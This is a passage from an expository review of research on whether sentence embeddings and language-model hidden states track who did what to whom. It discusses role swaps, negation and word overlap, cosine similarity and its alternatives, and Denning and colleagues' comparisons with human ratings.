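For the MPNet model, swapping the nouns' roles lowers the score by 0.13, and changing the verb lowers it by 0.73. Compared with "the cat quickly chases the dog", the sentence "the dog quickly chases the cat" scores 2.85 for its nouns plus 0.73 for its verb, or 3.58. "The cat quickly pokes the dog" scores 2.98. The model would therefore treat the sentence with swapped roles as closer to the original than the one with a different verb.

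People may not disagree about that case, because chasing and poking are quite different acts. Nikolaev and Padó collected no human ratings, but the low weight on verbs contrasts with Arana and colleagues' arrangement task, where people sorted sentences mainly by verb.

Two further experiments support the idea that similarity in these models depends on which participants the sentences mention. In one, Nikolaev and Padó attached long modifiers to the subject, such as "that my brother saw yesterday". With ordinary BERT, sharing a modifier added 1.62 to the similarity, more than sharing both nouns and the verb combined. With the MPNet model, sharing a modifier added 1.01, while sharing both nouns added 2.14 when their roles were the same and 2.09 when they were swapped. Sentence-embedding training had made similarity depend mainly on the main participants, but not on what each of them did.

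The other experiment used sentences about three animals, in which one sells or shows another to the third. Adding the number of nouns in matching positions barely improved a regression that included the number of shared nouns. For the MPNet model, the share of variation explained rose from 0.744 to 0.745.

Nikolaev and Padó suspect that the sentence transformers rely on nouns because of their training data. Both models learned from more than a billion pairs of texts, including Reddit conversations and duplicate questions. The two texts in a pair usually concern the same people and things, so a model can match them by their nouns and rarely has to notice that two participants have changed places. This explanation is plausible, but Nikolaev and Padó did not test it by training a model on different data.

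### Role swaps and negation in current embedding models

Newer models do better than these results might suggest. Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models on more than 13,000 triplets. To make the distractors, a program converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one thing in the graph and turned the result back into a sentence. They kept a distractor only if a separate model classified it as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of the distractors and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

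| Change made to the sentence | Distractor at least as close as the true paraphrase |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by a more general one | 8.69% |
| A detail removed | 10.33% |
| Roles swapped | 20.84% |
| Negation added | 29.17% |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 30.96% |

The models got about 80% of the role swaps right, well above the 50% expected from guessing. A model that only counted shared words would do far worse than guessing on most of these triplets, because the paraphrases in the larger source collection share relatively few words with the originals.

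However, several features of the test make it easier than the tiger sentences. The program could swap any two parts of the graph, not just an agent and a patient. The contradiction filter removed swaps that another model had failed to detect, which may have been the hardest ones. The two checkers also judged between 34% and 45% of the generated sentences less fluent than the originals, and clumsy wording could lower a distractor's similarity for reasons unrelated to meaning.

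Li and colleagues included the same MPNet sentence transformer that Nikolaev and Padó had examined, and singled it out as robust to every kind of change. The two findings are compatible. A triplet counts as correct however small the margin, so a swap that lowers the similarity only slightly will do if the paraphrase happens to be very close. One of the two source collections consists of paraphrases that keep nearly all the original words, and the models found it much easier. The best model overall, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.95 on that collection and 0.80 on the one with more varied wording. (The score combines accuracy on triplets with a measure of how well similarity separates paraphrases from distractors.)

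*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger and more recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. Under its stricter rule, the sentence and its paraphrase must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Both models were nearly perfect when the distractor named someone else, as when "Justin Fleming was originally from" became "Andrew Durante is originally from". They did much worse when the distractor changed an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation between the things described.

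In one of these harder triplets, a child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake, while in the distractor the child looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. The content words are the same and the child is the agent throughout; only the objects of the two verbs are swapped. Rizwan and colleagues list subject and object roles among the relations that cause trouble, but their example of a changed relation is a motorcycle parked inside or outside a building. The evidence that the newest embedding models confuse agents with patients is therefore less direct than the evidence that they miss small changes in closely matched sentences.

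The same study covers general language models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, with and without instruction tuning. Wording affected similarity in every layer, most strongly around the middle ones. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network. It helped in the second half, but the models still often failed on the harder triplets even in those layers.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces models' difficulty with negation to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in similar contexts, so training gives them similar vectors. The same is true of opposites such as "hot" and "cold".

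Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs from the STS benchmark, negated the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. People had rated the similarity of one pair, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine models placed the first sentence closer to its negation, and the ninth gave both comparisons a similarity of 0.95.

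Over the whole dataset, the result depended on how similar people had rated the original partner. For partners rated below 0.2, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases. This isn't much of a failure, because "the horse is not white" probably is more similar to "the horse is white" than a sentence about something else entirely. For partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases, and for partners rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77.25%. Nobody rated the negated sentences, so the test can't establish exactly where they belong on the scale. The errors are clearest in the top group, where the partner means almost the same as the original and the negation contradicts it.

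Cao also improved the models' handling of negation without retraining them. The method compares paraphrases with negations to find which numbers in an embedding help tell them apart, then gives those numbers more weight. Since this worked, the embeddings must have already contained information about negation, but the standard cosine gave it too little weight.

A sentence and its negation differ by a word, so some of the change in similarity may come from adding any word. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) controlled for this by inserting either "not" or an article such as "the" into the same sentences. In a good model, "not" should change the sentence's embedding more than the article does. On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, the Dutch model GroNLP separated the two kinds of change almost completely. With FastText, an older method, the article changed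 the embedding more. The inserted words could go in front of any word, so many of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical, and "not" didn't always negate the main statement.

Most of these tests compare a distractor that shares many words with the original sentence to a paraphrase that shares fewer, so a model can fail them even if its embeddings reflect the change in meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, kept word overlap equal in a small set of 80 pairs and found that reversing a statement moved the embedding further than paraphrasing it in 29 of 36 comparisons. A sentence and its opposite therefore have high similarity partly because reversing a statement takes so few words.

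## Cosine similarity between hidden states

Once each sentence has a representation, cosine similarity reduces two of them to a single number. Each number in the list is the output of one unit of the network. To get the cosine, multiply the two lists unit by unit, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling every entry in one vector doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so only the direction of a vector matters. Before applying the formula, researchers have to decide which token's hidden state to use, from which layer, and whether to rescale the units.

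### Choosing a token and a layer

For GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the fourth model in their study, Denning and colleagues used the hidden state of the full stop at the end of the sentence. For BERT, they used the hidden state of the classification token, a special token placed before the first word to represent the whole input.

The full stop is the natural token to compare in a left-to-right model, because it comes last and only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole sentence. Adding layers doesn't change this, because at every layer a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The full stop is also the same token in every sentence, so any difference between the hidden states of two full stops must come from their positions or from the words before them.

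Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens is a common alternative, but in these models it makes sentences look more alike when they begin with the same words. For example, "The tiger punched the panther." and "The tiger punched the leopard." have identical hidden states for their first four tokens. Denning and colleagues tried averages for all four models and the verb's hidden state for BERT, and got the same main result.

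Cosine similarity also depends on the layer. Before the first layer, a full stop's vector reflects only the token and perhaps its position, so the vectors of two full stops are nearly identical whatever their sentences mean. At the last layer, GPT-2 uses the full stop's hidden state to predict the next word, which will usually begin a new sentence, so some information about the old sentence may no longer be useful. Denning and colleagues reported results for the last layer and also checked the others.

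Earlier work had found that similarities computed in late layers had little or no correlation with human ratings of word pairs, which was another reason to distrust those layers. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced much of this weak correlation to a few units with very large values.

### How a few units can dominate

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) differ in two of their three units, but their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.990, because their dot product is 100 and each has length √101. The first unit contributes all of the dot product, although it has the same value in both vectors and so can't distinguish them.

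Subtracting the mean of each unit (10, 0.5 and 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). These point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. The change is so extreme because the means come from only two vectors, and any two different vectors lie on opposite sides of their midpoint. A mean over many sentences gives a more sensible answer. If that mean were (10, 0, 0), the two vectors would become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.

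Timkey and van Schijndel looked for such units in four transformers from 2018 and 2019, using half a million random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They split each cosine into the contributions of its units, then removed the biggest contributors and checked how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. The table gives some of their results and includes, for comparison, Word2Vec, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector.

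| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest unit | Variation still explained without that unit | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

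A unit with a large but nearly constant value pushes every cosine towards 1 and leaves the order of the pairs mostly intact. If the value is large and also varies a lot, the unit determines which pairs count as similar. GPT-2's largest unit mostly just raises the cosines, since removing it leaves 82% of the variation explained. BERT's largest unit determines which pairs count as similar, and removing it changes almost all of them.

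These units affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel set one unit at a time to zero and measured how the predicted words changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant units hardly changed the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. The dominant units reacted most strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. Denning and colleagues took their sentence representations from these two positions, so a raw cosine between two of them could be high simply because both came from a full stop.

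Some later models have the same problem. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, examined 19 models and called nine of them crowded, meaning that one unit held more than 1% of the total variance. The nine include Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models from 2024. In most of the models trained for sentence similarity, the variance was well spread across units. GPT-2 was the worst case. One of its 768 units held 41% of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

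### Standardising and the Fisher transformation

Standardising the units deals with both problems. Researchers compute each unit's mean and standard deviation over a large collection of text, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, as Denning and colleagues did with each participant's ratings. This prevents any unit from dominating the cosine similarity because of its scale.

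Even after the mean is subtracted, a unit with a large standard deviation can dominate the cosine. Suppose the first unit has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, while the other two have means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. Two sentences with vectors (30, 1, 0) and (30, 0, 1) become (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) after centring, and their cosine is still 0.998. Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. Timkey and van Schijndel found this pattern in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where centring alone brought little improvement. Across four collections of rated word pairs, centring and then dividing by the standard deviations brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer except some early ones in BERT. The late layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers did, or better.

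Denning and colleagues standardised each unit over sentences from COCA, a large corpus of American English. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) also standardised each unit before computing cosines in *When word order matters*, which compares models with human ratings and brain responses. The corpus averages should be computed over the same kind of token as the representations. For example, if a unit is near 180 at every full stop and near 0 elsewhere, subtracting its average over all words leaves most of the 180 at the full stops.

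Standardising gives every unit the same weight, so a unit that barely varies and that the model barely uses counts as much as one that carries important information. This is a more defensible default than letting three units dominate the similarity score, but the researcher is still choosing the weights rather than deriving them from how the model uses each unit.

Denning and colleagues then applied the Fisher transformation to each cosine r:

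z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The Fisher z-transformation stretches the cosine scale near its ends, where values are squeezed together. A step from 0.10 to 0.15 becomes about 0.05, while a step from 0.90 to 0.95 becomes 0.36. The transformation is meant to bring the distribution closer to a bell curve and reduce bias in averages over many sentence sets. For example, the plain average of 0.50 and 0.99 is 0.745, but averaging the transformed values and converting back gives 0.92.

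A larger cosine always gives a larger z, so the transformation never changes which of two sentence pairs is more similar. It can change which of two groups of pairs has the higher average, because it gives more weight to differences between cosines near 1. Statisticians normally use it for correlation coefficients. It also suits cosines, because the cosine of two vectors equals their correlation when the numbers in each vector average zero. Parupudi found that cosine and correlation rank sentence pairs in almost exactly the same order.

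### Cosines and ratings as numbers

A rating of 80 out of 100 can't be treated as equivalent to a cosine of 0.80, because the usual level of a cosine depends on the model, the layer and the normalisation. In raw GPT-2, random pairs of sentences average 0.996, so a pair with a cosine of 0.95 is less alike than most. After standardising, 0.95 would mean that the two sentences were nearly the same. The ends of the scales don't correspond either. A cosine of 0 means that the hidden states are at right angles and −1 means that they point in opposite directions, while the bottom of the slider means that a person found the sentences completely different.

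Rescaling human ratings and cosine similarities to run from 0 to 1 aligns their endpoints, but not necessarily the values in between. Suppose a model's rescaled similarity is always the square of the rescaled human rating. The model ranks all the pairs in the same order as people do, but a pair that people rate 0.5 gets 0.25. A reader who compared these numbers directly would conclude that the model underestimates similarity for pairs in the middle of the range, when only the shape of the scale is different.

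One remedy is to compare only the order of the conditions, as Denning and colleagues do. This comparison can't measure how large a disagreement is, because a gap of 20 points on a slider has no equivalent difference in cosine similarity.

The other remedy is a rank correlation over many pairs. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki use a partial Spearman correlation, which removes the effect of a third variable, in this case the difference in length between the two sentences. Without that step, a model's similarity scores might correlate with human ratings partly because both are lower when a short sentence is paired with a long one.

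### Objections to cosine as a measure of meaning

Standardising doesn't answer the deeper objection that training may not determine the cosines in the first place. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue this for recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* These systems predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of two learned vectors, which is the cosine without the division by the vectors' lengths. The invented example below has one user and two films.

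| User | Film A | Film B | Predicted scores for A and B | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.60 |
| (10, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, −1) | 3 and 1 | −0.92 |
| (0.1, 1) | (20, 1) | (20, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.995 |

Multiplying the first number in the user's vector by ten and dividing the first number in each film's vector by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. But this kind of rescaling can give the cosine between the films almost any value. If training rewards only the predictions, it doesn't favour one scaling over another.

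Steck and colleagues prove that this happens with one common method of training such a system, which penalises large values in the product of the user and item matrices. In a special case, one permissible scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. Another common method penalises the two matrices separately and gives unique cosines, but nobody has shown that these are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, the cosines between items were very different depending on the training method and the scaling, even though the data were the same.

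Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where training methods may scale the units differently in each layer. A language model's final step also takes a dot product, between the last hidden state and a vector for each possible next word, so a similar exchange of scale is possible in principle. Standardising removes the effect of this rescaling, because multiplying a unit by ten also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by ten, leaving the standardised values unchanged. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to raw cosines than to those of Denning and colleagues, though it is still unclear whether equal weights are the right ones.

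In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) question whether the closeness of two vectors indicates much about the information in them. Using four models of the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra), they represented each sentence by the average over its tokens, by the classification token, and by one token picked at random. They measured the cosines between these three versions of each sentence in a set that included 1,000 in English. Then they trained simple classifiers on each version for 216 tasks in morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning.

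Vectors that lay close together did not reliably give similar performance, although they should if closeness means that they hold similar information. In Electra and DeBERTa, the average and the classification token were almost at right angles, yet they gave close results on most types of task. In RoBERTa, all the versions lay close together, but their results differed widely.

Two vectors at right angles might contain different clues that happen to be equally useful. To test this, Nastase and Merlo trained a network to recognise the pattern of phrases in a sentence, such as a noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase and a verb phrase. They used 4,004 sentences with 14 patterns, trained the network on one version of the representations and tested it on the others. For BERT and Electra it still worked well, so the different versions must encode this information in much the same way.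 (With DeBERTa the network failed to detect the patterns at all.)

Two hidden states can have a low cosine similarity even if a classifier treats them identically. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of about 0.01, but a classifier that uses only the third unit gives the same output for both. Cosine adds up all the units with fixed weights, while a classifier can learn which combination of units to use.

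The result is only indirectly relevant to the tiger sentences, because Nastase and Merlo compared different representations of one sentence, whereas Denning and colleagues compared the same kind of representation across different sentences. A constant difference between classification tokens and averages could put the two at right angles without affecting how sentences compare with one another. In both cases, a low cosine is weak evidence that two vectors lack shared information, and a high cosine is weak evidence that they agree on any particular point, such as who the agent is. A later section describes attempts to find role information with classifiers.

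Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT's word vectors understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments, even after accounting for words with several meanings. This bias should matter little when comparing "the tiger punched the panther" with its passive and its role-swapped version, because all three use the same content words. It could matter more when comparing a sentence with a paraphrase that uses rarer words.

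### Other ways to compare the vectors

Other measures reduce the influence of large units without standardising. Spearman correlation ranks the units within each vector and correlates the ranks. For (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), the ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, so the Spearman correlation is 0.5, while the cosine similarity is 0.990. The 10 counts only as the largest value, no matter how large it is. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors on each unit, so a difference of 10 counts ten times as much as a difference of 1. In Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which squares the differences first, it counts a hundred times as much.

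Parupudi compared 19 such measures on seven collections of sentence pairs. In the nine crowded models, the average Spearman correlation with the human labels was 0.053 higher with the rank-based measure than with cosine, and 0.028 higher with Manhattan distance. In the ten well-spread models, the best alternative improved on cosine by only about 0.001. The choice of measure therefore matters mainly for general language models, the kind that Denning and colleagues tested.

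Another option is to remove the directions in which the vectors vary most. When Parupudi removed the top ten, cosine's average correlation in the crowded models rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures lost almost all their advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions had little effect. But the top directions can also contain useful information, and removing them slightly lowered the scores of the well-spread models.

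Alternatives to cosine similarity probably won't help a model that barely distinguishes two sentences with swapped roles. The crowded models gained least on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The best alternative added 0.030 on PAWS, compared with 0.087 on the STS benchmark. If only a small part of a vector depends on who did what, a measure that treats all units alike will give that part little weight.

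In *Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons*, Tessari, Yao and Hogan (2024) generated random vectors with increasing numbers of dimensions. As the number grew, the cosines clustered more tightly around 0 when the entries could be positive or negative, and around about 0.75 when all were positive. A cosine that is common between random vectors with few dimensions can therefore be rare between vectors with many. For random vectors centred on zero, the typical distance of the cosine from 0 is about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. This is 0.036 for GPT-2's 768 units and 0.016 for Llama 2's 4,096.

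Their replacement, the Dimension Insensitive Euclidean Metric or DIEM, starts from the Euclidean distance d between the vectors:

DIEM = (v_max − v_min) / σ² × (d − E[d])

Here v_max and v_min are the largest and smallest values that a unit can take, E[d] is the expected distance between two random vectors of the same size, and σ² is the variance of that distance. Random pairs score about 0 on average, and lower scores mean greater similarity. For vectors of 12 numbers between 0 and 1, identical vectors score −23.35 and the most distant possible pair scores 34.61.

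DIEM would make it easier to compare scores between models with different numbers of units. It would change less within a single layer of a single model, where everything in its formula except the Euclidean distance d is constant, so DIEM must rank sentence pairs exactly as d does. This ranking differs from cosine's only because distance also depends on vector length. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 but are 2 apart. If all the vectors have length 1, then d² = 2 − 2cos, and the two rankings are the same. Parupudi found that Euclidean distance did no better than cosine, and slightly worse in crowded models.

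*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) adapts DIEM to compare the weights of language models. It criticises DIEM's assumption that the values are random, because many real weights are near zero and a few are extreme. Hidden states with dominant units also break this assumption. Breaking it hardly affects a rank correlation, because a wrong value for E[d] shifts every score by the same amount. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki repeated their analysis with DIEM and got similar results.

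Other researchers keep the cosine and try to explain it. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, a method that re-expresses vectors along axes that are as statistically independent as possible. Many of these axes have a recognisable meaning, and the cosine is the sum of the contributions from each axis. For sentences about a tiger and a panther, these contributions might show whether a high score came from the animals, the punching or the grammatical form, which the cosine alone can't show.

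## Active, passive and role-swapped sentences in people and four models

Denning and colleagues started from 94 active sentences in which one person acts on another, and wrote four further versions of each. They adapted the sentences from an earlier brain-imaging experiment. For the base sentence "the lawyer saved the author", the four versions are:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
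| Opposite roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

The main comparison is between the two versions that keep the original nouns and verb, "the author was saved by the lawyer" (the passive) and "the author saved the lawyer" (the role swap).

The other two versions are controls that replace the nouns and verb with near-synonyms. For anyone who judges by meaning, the reworded active, "the attorney rescued the writer", should be the closest of the four to the base. The reworded passive, "the attorney was rescued by the writer", should be the furthest, because its words, form and roles all differ.

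### Experiment 1

The models were BERT (110 million parameters), GPT-2 Small (117 million), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Persimmon (8 billion), none of them fine-tuned. In all four, the role-swapped sentence was closer to the base sentence than the passive was.

| Model | z | Estimated share of sets in which the role swap is closer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.34 | 95–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8.23 | 88–98% |
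| Llama 2 | 6.86 | 77–91% |
| Persimmon | 7.14 | 87–97% |

The z is a test statistic that measures how consistently one version scores higher than another across the sets. In a single comparison, a z of about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. With 94 sets, the maximum is about 8.4, reached when the same version scores higher in every set, and BERT is close to it. A high z doesn't mean the difference in cosine is large. These figures are for the last layer, but the main result held across layers.

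People showed the opposite pattern, rating the passive as much more similar to the base sentence than the role swap (z = 9.27). Denning and colleagues recruited 120 people, with an average age of 20, through their university, UCLA, and dropped three who had left answers out. Each of the remaining 117 rated four sentence pairs from 1 to 100, one of each kind. The pairs came from different sets, so nobody read the same base sentence twice. The z value comes from a regression on individual ratings, so it doesn't show that people were more consistent than BERT.

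People rated only 24 of the 94 sets, with about five raters per pair. In those 24 sets alone, the role swap was still significantly closer than the passive in all four models (p < 0.001), so the choice of sentences doesn't explain the disagreement.

The controls show how strongly people relied on roles. They rated the passive and the reworded active about equally (z = 0.29), which also suggests that the synonyms were good enough. They also rated the role swap and the reworded passive about equally (z = 1.15), with the role swap slightly lower, although the role swap shares all its words with the base sentence and the reworded passive shares only "the". This fits the suggestion by Medin and colleagues that comparing two things partly creates their features, since a pair that differs only in its roles draws attention to the roles.

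Shared words may still have raised people's ratings somewhat. Five ratings per pair are too few to detect a small effect, and the kind of version explained only about a quarter of the variation between individual ratings.

### Grammar or wording?

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more than thematic roles do. But the role-swapped sentence also has the same words and length as the base sentence, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The table below gives each version's word overlap with the base sentence, counted as before, and its similarity rank.

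| Version | Word overlap | Rank in all four models | Rank for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | 1.00 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Passive | 0.67 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Reworded active | 0.14 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Reworded passive | 0.11 | 4 | 3–4 |

A program that only counted shared words would rank the four versions exactly as the models do. Denning and colleagues accept that word overlap may be why the passive and the role swap both score higher than the reworded active. They think overlap doesn't affect their main comparison, between the passive and the role swap, because both contain the same nouns and verb. But the passive also adds "was" and "by", and in the earlier calculation with averaged word vectors, those two words alone lowered a cosine from 1 to 0.88.

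An active base sentence makes the two explanations hard to separate, because English marks the passive with "was" and "by". Length is also hard to separate from voice, because these two words make the passive longer. If each word is one token, the full stop is the sixth token in the base sentence and the role swap, and the eighth in the passive. The position of the full stop can't fully explain the effect, because BERT shows the effect most consistently and its sentence representation comes from a token that is always first. Noun order can't explain the result at all, since the passive and the role swap both mention the author before the lawyer.

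Word overlap can produce a result like this one in other models. Frias compared reversed statements with faithful restatements in nine setups of embedding models. When the reversals shared most of their words with the original (an overlap of about 0.72) and the restatements shared few (about 0.06), the reversal was closer to the original in all 180 comparisons. In the same study, the restatement was mostly closer once overlap was equal. The role swap and the passive differ much less in overlap, and Frias tested reversed decisions and instructions, so the same might not happen when agents and patients are swapped.

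The disagreement between people and models holds whether grammatical form or wording drives the models' similarities. People read the same sentences, with the same differences in word overlap and length, and still rated the passive as closer to the original than the role-swapped sentence was. It is therefore fair to conclude that roles affect the models' similarities less than some combination of form and wording does, though the experiment doesn't show that form matters more than wording.

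As with the tiger sentences, adding the other passive, "the lawyer was saved by the author", would even out the extra words. Experiment 2 includes such comparisons.

### Experiment 2: twelve ways to give someone milk

The sentences in Experiment 2 describe one person giving something to another. Denning and colleagues wrote each event in 12 grammatical structures, twice per structure, so that each person was the giver once. This produced 50 sets of 24 sentences, or 1,200 in total. They wanted the variety mainly to train classifiers, which a later section describes, but they also repeated the similarity analysis.

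The structures differ in up to three features. A sentence can be active or passive. It can put the recipient straight after the verb ("gave the woman the milk") or after "to" ("gave the milk to the woman"). It can also be a simple sentence or a cleft, which is split in two to highlight one part ("it was the man who gave the woman the milk"). The table compares some of the structures with "the man gave the woman the milk".

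| Features that differ | Same roles | Opposite roles | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (use of "to") | The man gave the milk to the woman | The woman gave the milk to the man | 0.83 |
| 1 (cleft) | It was the man who gave the woman the milk | It was the woman who gave the man the milk | 0.63 |
| 1 (passive) | The woman was given the milk by the man | The man was given the milk by the woman | 0.50 |
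| 2 (passive, "to") | The milk was given to the woman by the man | The milk was given to the man by the woman | 0.44 |
| 3 (all) | It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man | It was the milk that was given to the man by the woman | 0.36 |

If roles shape a model's representations, same-role pairs should have higher cosines than opposite-role pairs with the same number of differences. The next table shows which kind of pair was more similar, with the z value in brackets.

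| Features that differ | BERT | GPT-2 Small | Llama 2 | Persimmon | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opposite (17.05) | Opposite (11.05) | Opposite (6.69) | Opposite (6.58) | Not rated |
| 1 | Neither (1.94) | Same (5.06) | Same (3.52) | Same (4.70) | Same (6.25) |
| 2 | Neither (0.52) | Opposite (2.78) | Neither (0.71) | Neither (0.20) | Same (7.90) |
| 3 | Neither (0.01) | Opposite (4.46) | Neither (0.15) | Neither (0.52) | Same (t = 3.04) |

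The models gave the expected answer in three of 16 cases, all of them pairs that differed in one feature. People gave it in all three groups they rated.

In every model, similarity also fell as the number of differing features rose, whichever roles the sentences had. Denning and colleagues again take this as evidence that syntax has a strong influence. But the wording changes along with the syntax. In the examples above, word overlap falls from 0.83 to 0.36 as more features change, and the sentences grow from 7 to 13 words.

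Each row of the table uses the same words in the same-role and opposite-role columns, so word overlap can't explain a difference between the two columns. This makes Experiment 2 a better test of roles than Experiment 1, at least where the sentences differ in one or more features.

### Pairs with no difference in features

The largest z values in the table are the hardest to interpret. Two sentences with the same roles and no difference in features must be clefts that highlight different parts, such as "it was the man who gave the milk to the woman" and "it was the milk that the man gave to the woman", because otherwise they would be identical. Opposite-role pairs can also be clefts of this kind, or they can have exactly the same structure, as in "the man gave the woman the milk" and "the woman gave the man the milk".

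Denning and colleagues describe computing cosines for every pair within a set, and mention leaving out identical structures only when training the classifiers. By that description, each set has ten same-role pairs with no difference in features and 22 opposite-role pairs, 12 of which have identical structures. These 12 are role swaps like those in Experiment 1, with every word in common.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the 12 identical-structure pairs always have higher cosines than the same-role pairs, and that roles make no difference to the other ten. A rank-sum test, which compares the order of two groups of scores, would then give a z of about 17.5 over the 50 sets, close to BERT's 17.05. The result in this row may therefore do little more than repeat the role-swap finding from Experiment 1, and it shouldn't count as separate evidence that models ignore roles.

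### Which person comes first

Noun order could explain some of the results in Experiment 2, including the apparent successes, though it was not a factor in Experiment 1. The passive structures all mention the recipient before the giver, and the active structures all mention the giver first, except "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to". Two sentences with the same roles therefore usually mention the man and the woman in the same order if both are active or both are passive, and in opposite orders if only one is passive.

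The more features differ between two sentences, the more likely one is active and the other passive. The following totals cover the 12 structures.

| Features that differ | Pairs of structures | Same noun order when roles are the same | Same noun order when roles are opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

If a model represents which person comes first but not who gave what to whom, same-role pairs will tend to be closer when one feature differs, and opposite-role pairs will tend to be closer when two or three differ. GPT-2 shows this pattern. Its success with one-feature pairs is therefore poor evidence that it is sensitive to roles, and its failures with the other pairs may also come from representing order but not roles.

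Llama 2 and Persimmon fit this explanation less well. Both put same-role pairs closer when one feature differed, but neither showed the reverse when two or three did. They may be weakly sensitive to roles, enough to offset the effect of noun order, or the effect of noun order may be too small to detect in those groups. BERT shows no clear sensitivity to roles or noun order. Denning and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that the pairs could be grouped in other ways. Separating the pairs by noun order would be more informative than grouping them by how many features differ.

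People can't have relied on noun order. It would usually have given the right answer for the one-feature pairs they rated, which compared two actives or two passives. But all the two-feature pairs they rated compared an active sentence with a passive one. Noun order would usually have given the wrong answer there, yet people still rated the same-role pairs higher.

### How good are the human ratings?

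The ratings for Experiment 2 come from two groups, and Denning and colleagues report two coding errors that affected the first group. Each of the 121 participants in this group rated two pairs of interest, one with the same roles and one with opposite roles. The first error limited these pairs to 12 of the 50 sets. The second meant that one of each participant's pairs differed in two features and the other in three, so a participant's two ratings could differ because of the grammar rather than the roles.

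The second group of 120 people each rated four pairs, drawn from all 50 sets and mixed with 18 fillers. Each person rated a same-role and an opposite-role pair that differed in one feature, and two more pairs that differed in two features, which allows a proper comparison within each person.

For pairs that differed in one or two features, 70.3% of participants rated the same-role sentences as more similar (95% confidence interval 62% to 78.5%). If people rated at random, the figure would be near 50%, or a little lower if some gave ties. Almost three in ten people didn't show the expected preference, so human ratings are far from a perfect standard for these sentences. Some of the structures are awkward to read, and a single slider rating is imprecise even when the reader has understood both sentences.

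No one rated more than one three-feature pair, so this percentage can't be calculated for those pairs. Their comparison is between different people, all from the first group, and is the weakest of the three human results.

### The 2024 version

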